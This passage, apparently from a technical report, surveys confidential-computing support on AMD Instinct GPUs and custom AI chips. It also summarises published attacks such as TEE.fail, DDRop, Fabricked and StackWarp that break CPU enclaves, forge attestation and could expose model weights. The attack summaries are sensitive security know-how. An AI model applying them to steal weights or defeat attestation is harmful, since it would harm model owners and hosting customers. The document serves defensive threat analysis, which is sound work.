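| Encrypted links between accelerators? | Not documented for NeuronLink; the network between servers is encrypted | AWS documents the network encryption; it announced "secure communications" for Trainium2 in 2024 |
| Attestation that an outside customer can verify? | Only of the software image, on Inferentia and most Trainium2 instances | AWS documents it |
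| Encrypted memory? | Not documented for the accelerator; yes for the CPU's memory on Trainium1, Trainium2 and Inferentia2 servers | AWS documents the CPU encryption |

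## Do AMD GPUs and other custom chips support it?

AMD says its newest data-centre GPU, the Instinct MI455X, has a trusted execution environment (TEE). AMD launched the chip in July 2026 and has described the TEE only in outline. For the previous generation, the MI350 series, AMD advertises trusted firmware, hardware checks and encrypted communication, but no TEE in the GPU itself.

AMD has explained the CPU's role in much more detail. Its server processors have a feature called SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO), which lets a confidential virtual machine (CVM) accept a device such as a GPU into its trust boundary.

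### How SEV-TIO admits a device

SEV-TIO is AMD's implementation of the host's side of TDISP, the industry standard for admitting devices to a CVM. According to AMD's list of features by generation, it first appeared in EPYC 9005 server CPUs, so older EPYC servers cannot use it. The AMD Secure Processor, a coprocessor that manages the CVMs' encryption keys, handles most of the work.

AMD's 2023 white paper describes how the parts fit together. For a GPU that supports TDISP, the procedure would run as follows.

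1. The host's software detects the GPU and asks the Secure Processor to set up a protected session with it. The host carries the messages between the two, but they encrypt and authenticate everything they send.
2. The Secure Processor and the GPU agree on keys for the PCIe link. Hardware at both ends then encrypts the traffic.
3. The host configures the GPU and assigns it to the CVM. The Secure Processor tells the GPU to lock its security settings.
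4. Through the Secure Processor, the CVM obtains the GPU's certificates, measurements of its firmware and configuration, and a report on where its control registers should appear in memory.
5. The CVM compares that report with the hypervisor's actual arrangement. A dishonest hypervisor could map the registers in the wrong order, leave gaps or substitute those of another device. If everything matches, the CVM asks the Secure Processor to mark the pages as validated, and any later change by the hypervisor causes an error.
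6. The CVM tells the Secure Processor that it trusts the GPU. The Secure Processor records which CVM the GPU belongs to, and with what privileges, in a table that the hypervisor cannot write to.
7. The GPU starts running. Whenever it requests access to memory, the CPU's address-translation unit for devices looks it up in the table and applies the same ownership checks as it would to software inside the CVM.

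The CVM also needs a direct channel for sending commands to that address-translation unit. Normally the hypervisor passes them on, and a malicious hypervisor could ignore a command to discard old address translations.

These steps protect the CVM's memory from an untrusted device and protect data on the link, but they don't protect model weights once they are in the GPU's memory. AMD calls SEV-TIO "host-side support" and leaves it to the device to isolate customers' data from the controls available to host software. The measurements in step 4 can show that a GPU is running approved firmware, but this only helps if the firmware and hardware prevent the host from accessing that data.

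SEV-TIO also works with other manufacturers' devices if they support TDISP. Google's TPU 8tx uses the EPYC generation that introduced SEV-TIO, so customers might first encounter it with a Google accelerator.

### From the MI300 to the MI350

In a March 2025 interview for AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025), AMD security architect Nathan Nadarajah said that Instinct accelerators were "advancing GPU confidential computing capabilities", but he did not name a product that had them. AMD's main line of AI GPUs at the time was the MI300 series. Nadarajah also said that AMD has outside reviewers examine its hardware and firmware, but he gave no results for any Instinct chip.

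For the MI350 series, AMD advertises trusted firmware, verification of the hardware, secure sharing of a GPU among customers, and encrypted "GPU communication". "GPU communication" could mean the link with the CPU, the links between GPUs, or both.

AMD gives more detail for the MI350P, a card that fits into ordinary servers. A May 2026 brief lists secure boot, secure updates and recovery. The card also supports attestation based on DICE, a standard method for deriving a chip's identity from a hardware secret and measurements of its firmware. A customer could in principle use these features to detect a counterfeit card or altered firmware, but AMD does not say whether the host can read the card's 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

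The same brief claims that the MI350P and an EPYC 9005 CPU together secure applications and data "inside encrypted, trusted execution environments". AMD's technical explanation is that customers combine the two chips to use "Confidential AI using AMD SEV". SEV protects the CPU's memory, so this explanation doesn't show that the GPU itself supports confidential computing.

The hardware might be capable of more, since the MI350P is a PCIe device and the EPYC 9005 supports SEV-TIO, but AMD's brief mentions neither TDISP nor Trusted I/O. A developer that relied on the headline claim could send its weights to a GPU whose memory the operator can read.

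### The MI400 series

AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (April 2026) says that the MI400 family "extends the confidential AI trusted domain to encompass the GPU, via TDISP". It doesn't say this about the MI300 or MI350, which suggests that those earlier GPUs are outside the trusted domain.

The MI400 series includes the MI455X, for the largest AI models, and the MI430X, for scientific computing and government AI systems. AMD describes the MI455X's support for confidential computing most clearly in its white paper on the chip's architecture, where it says the GPU has a root of trust in its silicon and "supports a trusted execution environment (TEE) with Trusted I/O". A CVM does not need to trust the host's operating system, and its protection also covers traffic between the GPUs it uses.

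AMD designed the MI455X for Helios, a rack that connects 72 GPUs and has 31 TB of HBM, about 13 times as much as a server with eight NVIDIA B300s. Each GPU has a unit that can encrypt its traffic to the others with AES-256-GCM, the cipher NVIDIA uses between CPU and GPU. Since the GPUs do the encrypting, the switches between them should carry only ciphertext.

The encryption is optional, so a customer would need signed evidence that the operator had turned it on. In a July 2026 brief on Helios, AMD lists attestation of each device's identity and attestation during operation, but does not explain how a customer would obtain or check the reports. NVIDIA provides a verifier for its GPUs and publishes the reference measurements a customer needs.

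AMD presented the whole design at the Hot Chips conference in August, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The design covers the CPU, the GPU and the network card, and includes secure boot, a DICE-based root of trust, and encryption on every link with keys that change frequently.

NVIDIA's confidential mode leaves the network card outside the protected area, so data passing between servers has to take a slow route through the CPU. If AMD's network card can join the confidential VM's trust boundary, GPUs in different racks could exchange data directly, which would remove one of the main obstacles to confidential training of frontier models. ServeTheHome's report gives no measurements of the speed or security of this arrangement.

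Helios also runs its fabric manager, which controls routing between GPUs, on the switches, whereas NVIDIA runs its fabric manager on the host. This removes one way for a compromised host to interfere. A customer would still need attestation to confirm what the switches are running.

### What remains unclear about the MI455X

On the current MI455X, a malicious hypervisor can undermine some integrity guarantees, which protect against tampering, although AMD says data and models remain confidential. ServeTheHome noticed this caveat in a footnote to AMD's presentation.

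The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition requires a TEE to protect data from alteration as well as disclosure. The footnote, as ServeTheHome reports it, does not specify which guarantees fail. An operator might be able to interfere with a model's work without being able to copy its weights.

AMD's CPU history is a reason to ask for more detail. Early versions of SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory but lacked strong protection against tampering. AMD later added SEV-SNP to stop hypervisors from replaying old data or remapping memory. Tampering can sometimes help an attacker read protected data, so AMD's assurance about confidentiality depends on technical details it has yet to explain. The wording "current MI455X" suggests a later version may fix the problem.

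AMD describes the MI400's protection in terms of TDISP, a PCIe standard, but the MI455X connects to its CPU through AMD's own Infinity Fabric. This connection gives the CPU direct, cached access to the GPU's memory, which makes sharing data faster. However, the hardware must block the hypervisor from using this access while still allowing the CVM to use it. AMD's white paper does not explain how the GPU distinguishes the CVM from the hypervisor, or how TDISP works over Infinity Fabric.

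AMD also lists "memory encryption" among Helios's security features without saying which memory it means. ServeTheHome's account of the presentation links it to SEV-SNP and external memory, probably the memory modules attached to the CPU. The HBM inside the GPU's package may therefore be unencrypted, as it is on NVIDIA's H100.

It is also unclear how a model would run confidentially across the whole rack. Helios has 18 trays, each with one CPU and four GPUs, and a virtual machine normally runs on a single server. A model spread over all 72 GPUs would presumably need 18 CVMs that verify one another before they share data. AMD says the rack can run workloads on groups of 4 to 72 GPUs, but does not describe how attestation would work for such a group.

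A single tray would avoid that problem for many models. Its four GPUs have 1,728 GB of memory in total, enough to hold a model of about 1.5 trillion parameters at one byte per parameter, with some space left for working data.

The MI455X can also be divided into up to eight partitions, which can be assigned to different virtual machines. TDISP allows a device to offer separate interfaces to separate CVMs, so several CVMs could conceivably share one GPU confidentially. AMD says its partitions securely isolate virtual machines from each other, but does not say whether they also block access by the hypervisor. NVIDIA does not allow its GPUs to be split in confidential mode.

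### What AMD means by "Confidential AI"

AMD uses the phrase "Confidential AI" for several things, most of which concern the CPU. On its page on the subject, AMD defines confidential computing as protecting data "while it is being processed in the CPU". It describes extending that protection to accelerators as a key challenge and presents TDISP as the common protocol for doing so.

In its brief on confidential computing, AMD says SEV makes confidential AI possible by protecting workloads in CVMs. In a session scheduled for 22 July 2026, in the month of the MI400 launch, AMD presented EPYC processors with SEV as a "production-proven foundation" for running AI agents.

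CPU protection is useful for an agent's passwords, customer records and tools, which can stay in the CVM, and it is enough for a small model that runs entirely on the CPU. It does not protect a large model's weights once they are in a GPU. Only AMD's statements about the MI400 series use "confidential computing" to mean protection along the whole path that weights take.

### Software and availability

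Software support is less mature than the hardware. Linux 6.19 includes link encryption but only "skeleton support" for assigning a protected device to a CVM, according to Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*. Williams notes that link encryption has some value on its own, because it authenticates the device and may stop an attacker from recording traffic with equipment inserted into the link.

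In February 2026, Kardashevskiy outlined a development plan in which device attestation comes last. Key release depends on that attestation. AMD publishes its work in progress, so a cloud company could adopt the code before it reaches standard Linux.

Progress on PCIe in Linux gives only a rough indication of progress on Helios, because Helios uses Infinity Fabric between CPU and GPU. The other part of the software is ROCm, AMD's equivalent of NVIDIA's CUDA. In an introduction to ROCm on Helios, AMD describes how operators can divide a rack into isolated groups of GPUs, but does not mention confidential computing or attestation. Isolating customers from each other protects them less than confidential computing would, because the operator controls the isolation.

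The MI455X was also very new when AMD described these features. AMD forecast large deployments of Helios in the second half of the year and expects the MI430X in 2027. It calls Helios a reference design, which other companies use to build their own systems. AMD's April paper warns that server makers or cloud providers must enable the security features of its EPYC CPUs, so two racks based on the same design might offer different protection.

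The same paper lists confidential computing services from AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. These are CVMs on AMD CPUs, and the list does not include Instinct GPUs. All the confidential accelerators Google Cloud names in its own range are made by NVIDIA, and AWS does not support SEV-SNP on its accelerator servers. A developer that wants to run its weights on a confidential MI455X should therefore ask the provider for the exact supported configuration and a working attestation procedure.

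### Does AMD have native support?

AMD says the MI455X supports confidential computing natively, but the available evidence does not show that customers can use this feature yet. Native support and joining a CPU's trust boundary also overlap. TDISP requires a device to isolate customers' data internally, so a GPU that fully implements it must have its own protection. NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, have such protection but still depend on a CVM.

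The MI350 series seems to have only some of the parts a TEE needs. Secure boot and attestation are required, but they are not enough without documented isolation from the host. AMD could settle whether either generation supports confidential computing by publishing a list of supported systems, a method for customers to verify the GPU, and a description of what prevents the hypervisor from reading its memory. An outside team could then test the isolation, as Gu and colleagues did on the H100.

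### Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta

Other AI companies design accelerators mainly for their own use. For frontier models, the most important are probably Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, and the chip OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. It is unclear whether any of them has a TEE.

A company has little commercial reason to publish a security manual for a chip that outsiders cannot rent, and may prefer not to describe its defences to attackers. A chip may therefore have protections that its maker has not documented. Google, for example, rents out Trillium TPUs without a documented confidential mode, but its own Private AI Compute service relies on a hardware enclave available since that generation. Even if such protections exist, an outside lab cannot make key release depend on an attestation report that it has no way to obtain.

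Attestation would serve a different purpose on each chip. An outside lab with weights on Maia would face the same problem as one that rents TPUs, because Microsoft both designs the chip and runs the Azure data centres that contain it. Such a lab could instead use Azure's confidential virtual machines with H100s.

Meta designs MTIA for its own data centres. When it runs its own models there, internal checks could be enough, as with Google and Gemini. Meta would need externally verifiable evidence only if it wanted to convince users or other companies.

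Attestation could be most useful on OpenAI's chip. When OpenAI announced the project in October 2025, it planned to install the chips in partners' data centres as well as its own. At a partner's site, OpenAI would own the weights and have a say in the chip's root of trust, but another company would run the building. Signed reports from the chip could prove to OpenAI that the partner's machine was genuine and unaltered. The chip would need to isolate its memory from the host, and OpenAI would need to control or closely supervise the signing keys.

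### Apple's own servers

Apple pursued a similar aim with its original Private Cloud Compute servers by protecting the whole server instead of placing a CVM on a machine with an untrusted host. The servers use Apple's own chips, with the same kind of secure boot and separate security processor as an iPhone. According to Apple, they run a reduced operating system that gives administrators no remote shell, and they keep no user data after answering a request.

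A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple records the approved software in a public log and publishes the programs for researchers to inspect. If Apple installed a secretly altered version, users' devices should refuse to send it data. In Google's Private AI Compute, the phone instead relies on Google to check that the servers are running approved software.

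Apple's chips also simplify the hardware problem because the CPU, GPU and AI processor share one pool of memory, so the weights do not have to cross a PCIe link to a separate accelerator. But the operating system remains part of the trusted computing base, whereas a CVM is designed to exclude the host's operating system. Apple's approach therefore depends heavily on outsiders being able to inspect the software.

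Apple built the system to protect users' requests, and it owns both the models and the servers. Other developers cannot rent these servers for their own model weights. The design is still relevant to developers that build their own chips because it shows how a company can give outsiders some evidence about servers it designs and runs itself.

### Answers to the six questions

The answers for AMD come from the company's own descriptions and ServeTheHome's account of its presentation.

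| Question | MI350 series, including MI350P | MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust and secure boot? | Yes; documented in most detail for the MI350P | Yes |
| Host blocked from the accelerator's memory? | Not documented | Announced, but a malicious hypervisor can undermine some integrity guarantees |
| Encrypted link to the CPU? | Unclear; AMD mentions encrypted "GPU communication" | Announced |
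| Encrypted links between accelerators? | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes, as an option |
| Attestation that an outside customer can verify? | The MI350P supports attestation, but AMD's brief gives no customer procedure | Announced, without a customer procedure |
| Encrypted memory? | Not documented for the GPU | Unclear for HBM; yes for the CPU's memory |

For the other chips, the most useful comparison is who would have to trust whom.

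| Chip | Confidential computing | Who would need the attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Maia | Open question | Outside labs whose models run on Azure |
| OpenAI and Broadcom's chip | Open question | OpenAI, when a partner runs the data centre |
| Meta MTIA | Open question | Mainly Meta itself |
| Apple's server chips | Similar aim, through a locked-down and inspectable server | Users' devices, which check the software before sending data |

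## What attacks have succeeded against these protections?

Researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU protections that confidential GPUs depend on, sometimes with cheap hardware attached to a server's memory and sometimes with software alone. None of these attacks read the memory of an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. But an attacker may not need to read it, because a model's weights first pass through a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and anyone who can fake or break into that machine can steal them there.

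### Attacks on the memory bus

A server keeps its main memory on removable modules, and a memory bus carries data between them and the CPU. The CPU encrypts a CVM's data before sending it over the bus. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, can record or disturb this encrypted traffic. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Since autumn 2025, academic teams have published four attacks that cost far less.

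| Attack | Made public | Memory type | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Stole an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Broke SGX and SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Stole an Intel key that vouches for SGX and TDX; stole a signing key from a program in an SEV-SNP machine |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Took control of TDX machines and forged their reports; had a more limited effect on SEV-SNP |

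Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They extracted the key within 45 minutes, SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is another way to access protected memory. KU Leuven says it requires only limited physical access to the motherboard. Both attacks work only with DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail extended them to the DDR5 memory in current servers.

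In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. They exploited the fact that Intel and AMD server memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An eavesdropper can therefore build a dictionary of ciphertexts for values that a program is likely to use, and recognise them when they appear. This works well on the small tables that some programs use to compute digital signatures, and it reveals the signing key. It should work badly on model weights, which are long runs of varied numbers, so an attacker would probably target keys instead.

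*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness, which is that the CPU cannot tell whether encrypted data in memory is current. The attack silently drops some writes, so the CPU continues with old data. On TDX, the researchers used this to switch a CVM into debug mode and forge its attestation reports.

TEE.fail and DDRop both require physical access to the server and control of the host's software. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes an account in which the whole TEE.fail attack takes three minutes.

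### How a stolen CPU key undermines a GPU

Chuang and colleagues stole the key from an Intel server whose attestation status was up to date. They could use it to sign a convincing TDX report for any machine, including one with no protection.

This matters for GPUs because a GPU's report doesn't prove which machine is using that GPU. The owner of the weights therefore depends on the approved software in the CVM to check its own GPU and send the weights only to that GPU. Only the CPU's report shows that this software is running.

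If the CPU's report is false, the CPU could be running any software. That software could pass along a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, collect the key and decrypt the weights in ordinary memory. The GPU's firewall and encryption would still work, but they wouldn't protect the weights because the weights would never reach the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack's main steps on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX. They presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let two applications, a notebook-hosting tool and a front end for a language model, pass NVIDIA's check while running outside any trusted execution environment (TEE). They did not steal a key from an NVIDIA GPU, forge a GPU report or read GPU memory. TEE.fail defeats NVIDIA's protections for the combined CPU and GPU system but not for the GPU on its own,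 although the account quoted by Schneier on Security describes it as defeating the protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

TDISP would not solve this problem by itself. It lets a genuine CVM check a device, but the owner still relies on the CPU's report to know that the CVM is genuine.

On AMD, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from encryption software running inside a CVM on a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation at the time. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from a malicious hypervisor, but it does not protect against someone tapping the bus. The AMD result was narrower because the stolen key belonged to the program, not to AMD's attestation system. A similar theft could still expose weights if the stolen key protected the channel through which the program receives the weights' decryption key.

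### Software attacks on SEV-SNP

Attacks that need no physical access are a more direct failure, because SEV-SNP and TDX are designed to stop a malicious host. A series of them has succeeded against AMD's SEV-SNP.

A group at ETH Zurich broke AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines (CVMs) three times in 2026 by interfering with the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. All three attacks mislead the AMD Secure Processor, which sets up the CVMs.

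- In Fabricked, a malicious host gains full access to a CVM's memory and forges attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that it works every time.
- In BreakFAST, the host tricks the Secure Processor into writing values that the attacker chose, as Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, explain.
- In Mior, the host leaves important memory protections switched off while the Secure Processor's checks still pass. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the attacker can then read and change a CVM's memory or forge its reports.

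None of these attacks involved a GPU. But AMD's MI455X also connects to its CPU through Infinity Fabric, so outsiders have good reason to test that connection before a lab relies on it.

Another attack, Skyfall, can read a CVM's data. Skyfall and Mior both became public in November 2026. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the server's start-up firmware. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists fixes dated 12 August but planned to give server makers some of the necessary firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Operators then have to get the update from their server maker and install it, so some servers may still be vulnerable.

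StackWarp, an attack from Germany's CISPA research centre, affects AMD's Zen processors from the first generation to the fifth. A host administrator can use it to run code inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD released its main fixes in July and October 2025, before the researchers published. The affected chips include the EPYC 9005 generation, which Google chose for TPU 8tx.

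A host can also learn from ciphertext without an interposer if the processor lets it read a CVM's encrypted memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several such attacks, including CipherSteal, which targets the input data of neural networks.

Shen and Qin's own attack, BadFuse, is harder to repair. It targets EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, and extracts the root secret from which a processor derives all its attestation keys. AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version so that a machine running old, vulnerable firmware cannot be passed off as up to date. But an attacker with the root secret can calculate the key for any version, including future ones.

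In a reply that Shen and Qin print, AMD said that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". It pointed out that BadFuse depends on an earlier attack, MilanLaunchy, which firmware has blocked since 2021, according to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*. That is not very reassuring, because the threat model for SEV-SNP assumes that the host can install older firmware, which is how Shen and Qin stole the secret. They showed this only on Milan, so an owner of weights can avoid the problem by refusing that generation.

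### Software attacks on TDX

Most of the recent evidence about Intel's TDX comes from a 2025 review by Google, with Intel's help. Google had the updated source code and a machine to test it on, and found one flaw that let a hypervisor fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and four less serious ones. According to CRN's *Intel*, the worst flaw involved live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that Intel has fixed all five.

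In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google published TDXRay, a side-channel attack in which a malicious host infers secrets from shared parts of the processor, such as its cache. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that developers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, mainly by avoiding memory accesses that depend on a secret, so protection depends on whoever writes the software in the CVM. In August, Intel (2026) released firmware for a further set of TDX vulnerabilities that it rated as high severity.

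The number of known attacks is a poor basis for ranking the two technologies, because researchers choose what to examine and a long list of fixed flaws may partly reflect close scrutiny. Both technologies have had more than one flaw that a malicious host could have used to get past the protections, and an owner has to expect another.

### Attacks on GPUs

Before GPUs had confidential modes, researchers reconstructed neural networks by observing traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. Gu and colleagues cite this work and conclude that encryption on both buses now makes such attacks harder. The NVLink connections on Hopper servers, however, are not encrypted.

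Researchers have also attacked GPUs through caches, electromagnetic signals and the boundaries between users who share a chip. Most of these attacks assume the attacker can run programs on the victim's GPU. In confidential mode, NVIDIA assigns each GPU to a single CVM, so an outsider would have to break into that CVM first.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) describes an attack on customers who share an NVIDIA GH200, which combines a Grace CPU with a Hopper GPU. From one partition of the chip, the attackers spied on another by timing how data moved between CPU and GPU memory. They could identify which language model the other customer was running with about 90% accuracy, and estimate the length of its prompts to within about five tokens on average. They did not obtain any weights or text.

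The same flaw lets two cooperating programs in separate partitions secretly exchange about 8,500 bits a second. Leaking the 397 GB of weights in Qwen3.5-397B at that rate would take almost 12 years, but a 256-bit decryption key would take only a fraction of a second. Malicious code would already have to be running where the key is held. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because it is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink.

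PAGE404 did not break NVIDIA's confidential mode, which does not allow a GPU to be split in this way and has no documented support for systems with Grace CPUs. But the attack suggests that closer links between CPU and GPU create new leaks, which is relevant to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin and AMD's Helios.

A Rowhammer attack causes memory faults by reading some cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. The title of *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), which is cited in *ShadowScope* (2025), describes such attacks on GPU memory as practical. Flipped bits corrupt a model more readily than they reveal it, so the attack mainly threatens integrity.

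There is less evidence about newer designs. Gu and colleagues could not test multi-GPU mode or TDISP-style direct access on their H100 server, so their findings don't show whether Blackwell's encrypted NVLink or a TDISP connection would withstand an attack.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both treat the bus attacks as out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies responded the same way to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

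The companies have a reasonable case. Intel points out that it described these limits in 2021, when it brought SGX to large servers. Cloud data centres have guards and locked racks. A customer who trusts the cloud company to keep strangers out still gains protection against hacked or dishonest administrators.

Vendors design server TEEs for physically secure data centres, but many customers use confidential computing because they don't trust the operator, and the operator can open its own servers at any time. Chuang and colleagues call this a clear gap in the threat model.

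The industry's definitions leave room for this confusion. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes long or invasive physical attacks, but an interposer that someone can fit in minutes without damaging a chip doesn't clearly count as either. NVIDIA encrypts the PCIe link partly to prevent tapping, but the CVM at the other end has no guaranteed protection against an interposer on its memory.

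In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the threat model too, and the fixes as additional protection. AMD's decision to release a fix seems to depend on whether one is feasible, as well as on the formal scope of the threat model.

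If a lab distrusts the company hosting its model weights, the objection is stronger than the vendors' case, because the lab should assume that the company can attach an interposer.

### Which defences remain

Firmware updates are the main defence against software attacks, and an owner can withhold a key until attestation shows that a server has the fix. AMD confirms that a CVM can use its attestation report to verify the fix for an earlier flaw that let administrators load malicious microcode (low-level instructions inside the CPU).

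Updates cannot fix some of these weaknesses because they are in the hardware. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in its current CPUs with a microcode update, according to Chuang and colleagues. The hardware also lacks a freshness check, which DDRop exploits. Intel's early SGX chips had stronger protection, but only for up to 512 MB of memory. Server makers wanted to protect a terabyte, so the designers dropped the checks that would have slowed the memory or limited its size. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on newer Xeons against attacks like Battering RAM, but an integrity check alone does not show that data is current, so it does not fully protect against DDRop.

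Newer interposers are also harder to detect with software. Intel and AMD added start-up checks after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by some of the same researchers, but Battering RAM evades them by behaving normally during start-up and interfering only later. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow down the memory, which a careful operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. Seals, cameras, locked racks and guards are therefore still necessary, and the owner of the weights needs some reason to trust these measures.

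After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began to require proof of location. They check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre or accept only listed CPUs. Intel suggests a similar check, in which a platform owner uses certificates to show which machines it controls. A list stops an attacker who has bought a server and stolen its key at home from posing as a data centre. Apple's record of the Google Cloud machines in Private Cloud Compute could serve the same purpose. However, someone has to vouch for the list, and if that is the operator, the workload's owner still has to trust the operator.

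Replacing keys limits the damage once a theft is noticed. A vendor can revoke a stolen attestation key, and an owner can encrypt the next version of a model with a new key. But an attacker who still has an interposer in place can steal the replacement, and a new key doesn't protect weights the attacker has already copied.

### How far the protection holds against each attacker

**A remote intruder** with only an ordinary customer account cannot use any of the CPU attacks described above, because they all require control of the host. Confidential computing is most useful against an intruder who gains that control. On fully updated servers, that intruder would need a new flaw in SEV-SNP or TDX, or a mistake in the lab's own software inside the CVM. Attestation would not reveal such a mistake.

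**A rogue administrator** controls the host and may also control the BIOS. Such an attacker could use Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior, Skyfall or StackWarp. The protection holds if the owner insists on current firmware, but it can lapse between the time a flaw is discovered and the time a fix is installed. On AWS's Trainium servers, where the hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, the main protection is that AWS doesn't give its administrators this control.

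**A technician with access to the rack** can install an interposer, but TEE.fail and DDRop also need control of the host's software. An operator can make these attacks much harder by never giving both kinds of access to the same person. Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP reliably protects against a technician who has both, or who works with an administrator. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much harder to attack, but such a technician can steal the weights or their key from the CPU side.

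**A state that controls the building** can combine all of these attacks, take as long as it needs and order the staff to help. Proof of location doesn't help, because the machine is where it should be and the guards obey the state. The CPU's protection would probably fail. The GPU's HBM might take longer to break into, but NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and the state could practise on its own GPUs.

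## Can weights be protected on an accelerator without its own enclave?

Weights can be only partly protected on such an accelerator. A developer can keep its weights encrypted until software it has approved is ready to load them. But an accelerator without a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to receive the weights in readable form, so the developer then depends on the cloud provider to keep everyone away from the chip.

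*Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 white paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, includes a design for accelerators without their own enclave. Anthropic has a practical interest in the problem because, as elsiejang1 notes, it runs its models on Trainium, Inferentia and TPUs as well as NVIDIA GPUs.

The white paper considers three parties, each of which treats the other two as possible attackers: the model's owner, the user who sends it data, and the service provider whose machines run it. An attacker may completely control every machine, including the enclaves' hosts, as well as the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights, but can't get inside an enclave. The paper doesn't cover training or the links between accelerators, although a frontier model needs many linked chips.

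### Two ways to include the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic first describe accelerators with native support, which decrypt the weights internally.

In the simplest version, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights. The CPU passes along data it cannot read, so the host needs no enclave. Alternatively, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. NVIDIA's GPUs work this way, which is why an attacker who forges a CPU's attestation report can steal weights without attacking the GPU. Giving the key only to the accelerator would prevent this attack, but NVIDIA has not documented such a mode.

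For an accelerator without native support for confidential computing, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a bridge that makes the accelerator an extension of the CPU's enclave. One method uses hardware to give the enclave exclusive access to the accelerator, for example by allowing only the CPU cores assigned to the enclave to communicate with it. The enclave writes the weights to a region of the accelerator's memory that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator returns its results to a similar region in the enclave.

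The other method treats an entire virtual machine as the enclave, with the accelerator inside it. This method is simpler to build, but the virtual machine's operating system and services become part of the trusted computing base.

With either method, the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede the bridge is "not airtight" and may leak through side channels. They also say a secure version needs memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator and a way to disable its debugging features. A bridge therefore cannot secure a chip that has no protections of its own.

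### Where the weights are exposed

| Location | State of the weights | Who might copy them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Encrypted | Someone who also gets the key |
| Enclave's memory | Readable by software inside | An intruder in the enclave; also the hypervisor, if the enclave is an ordinary virtual machine |
| Transfer buffer | Readable | The host, or another device with access to the buffer |
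| Link to the accelerator | Readable | Someone with a bus analyser |
| Accelerator's memory | Readable unless the chip encrypts it | Someone who controls the chip's firmware, registers or debugging port |
| Links between accelerators | Readable unless the chips encrypt them | Someone who taps the links |

The hypervisor normally controls which virtual machine can use a device. If it can reassign the accelerator, or keep its own access to the accelerator's memory, it can copy the weights after the enclave has loaded them. A secure connection between the enclave and the accelerator needs hardware that prevents this and wipes the accelerator's memory before anyone else uses the chip.

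Memory mapping matters because accelerators usually fetch data from the CPU's memory themselves. An address-translation unit limits which memory each device can reach, and whoever programs that unit can let a second device read the same buffer.

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) does not protect weights on an accelerator without its own enclave, because the CVM would have to pass them to the accelerator unencrypted through shared memory, which the host can read.

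The accelerator's firmware also handles readable weights, and altered firmware could send copies elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker might load an extra program onto the accelerator to do the same. Without a signed report from the chip, the owner of the weights has no independent way to detect either.

### Anthropic's trusted loader

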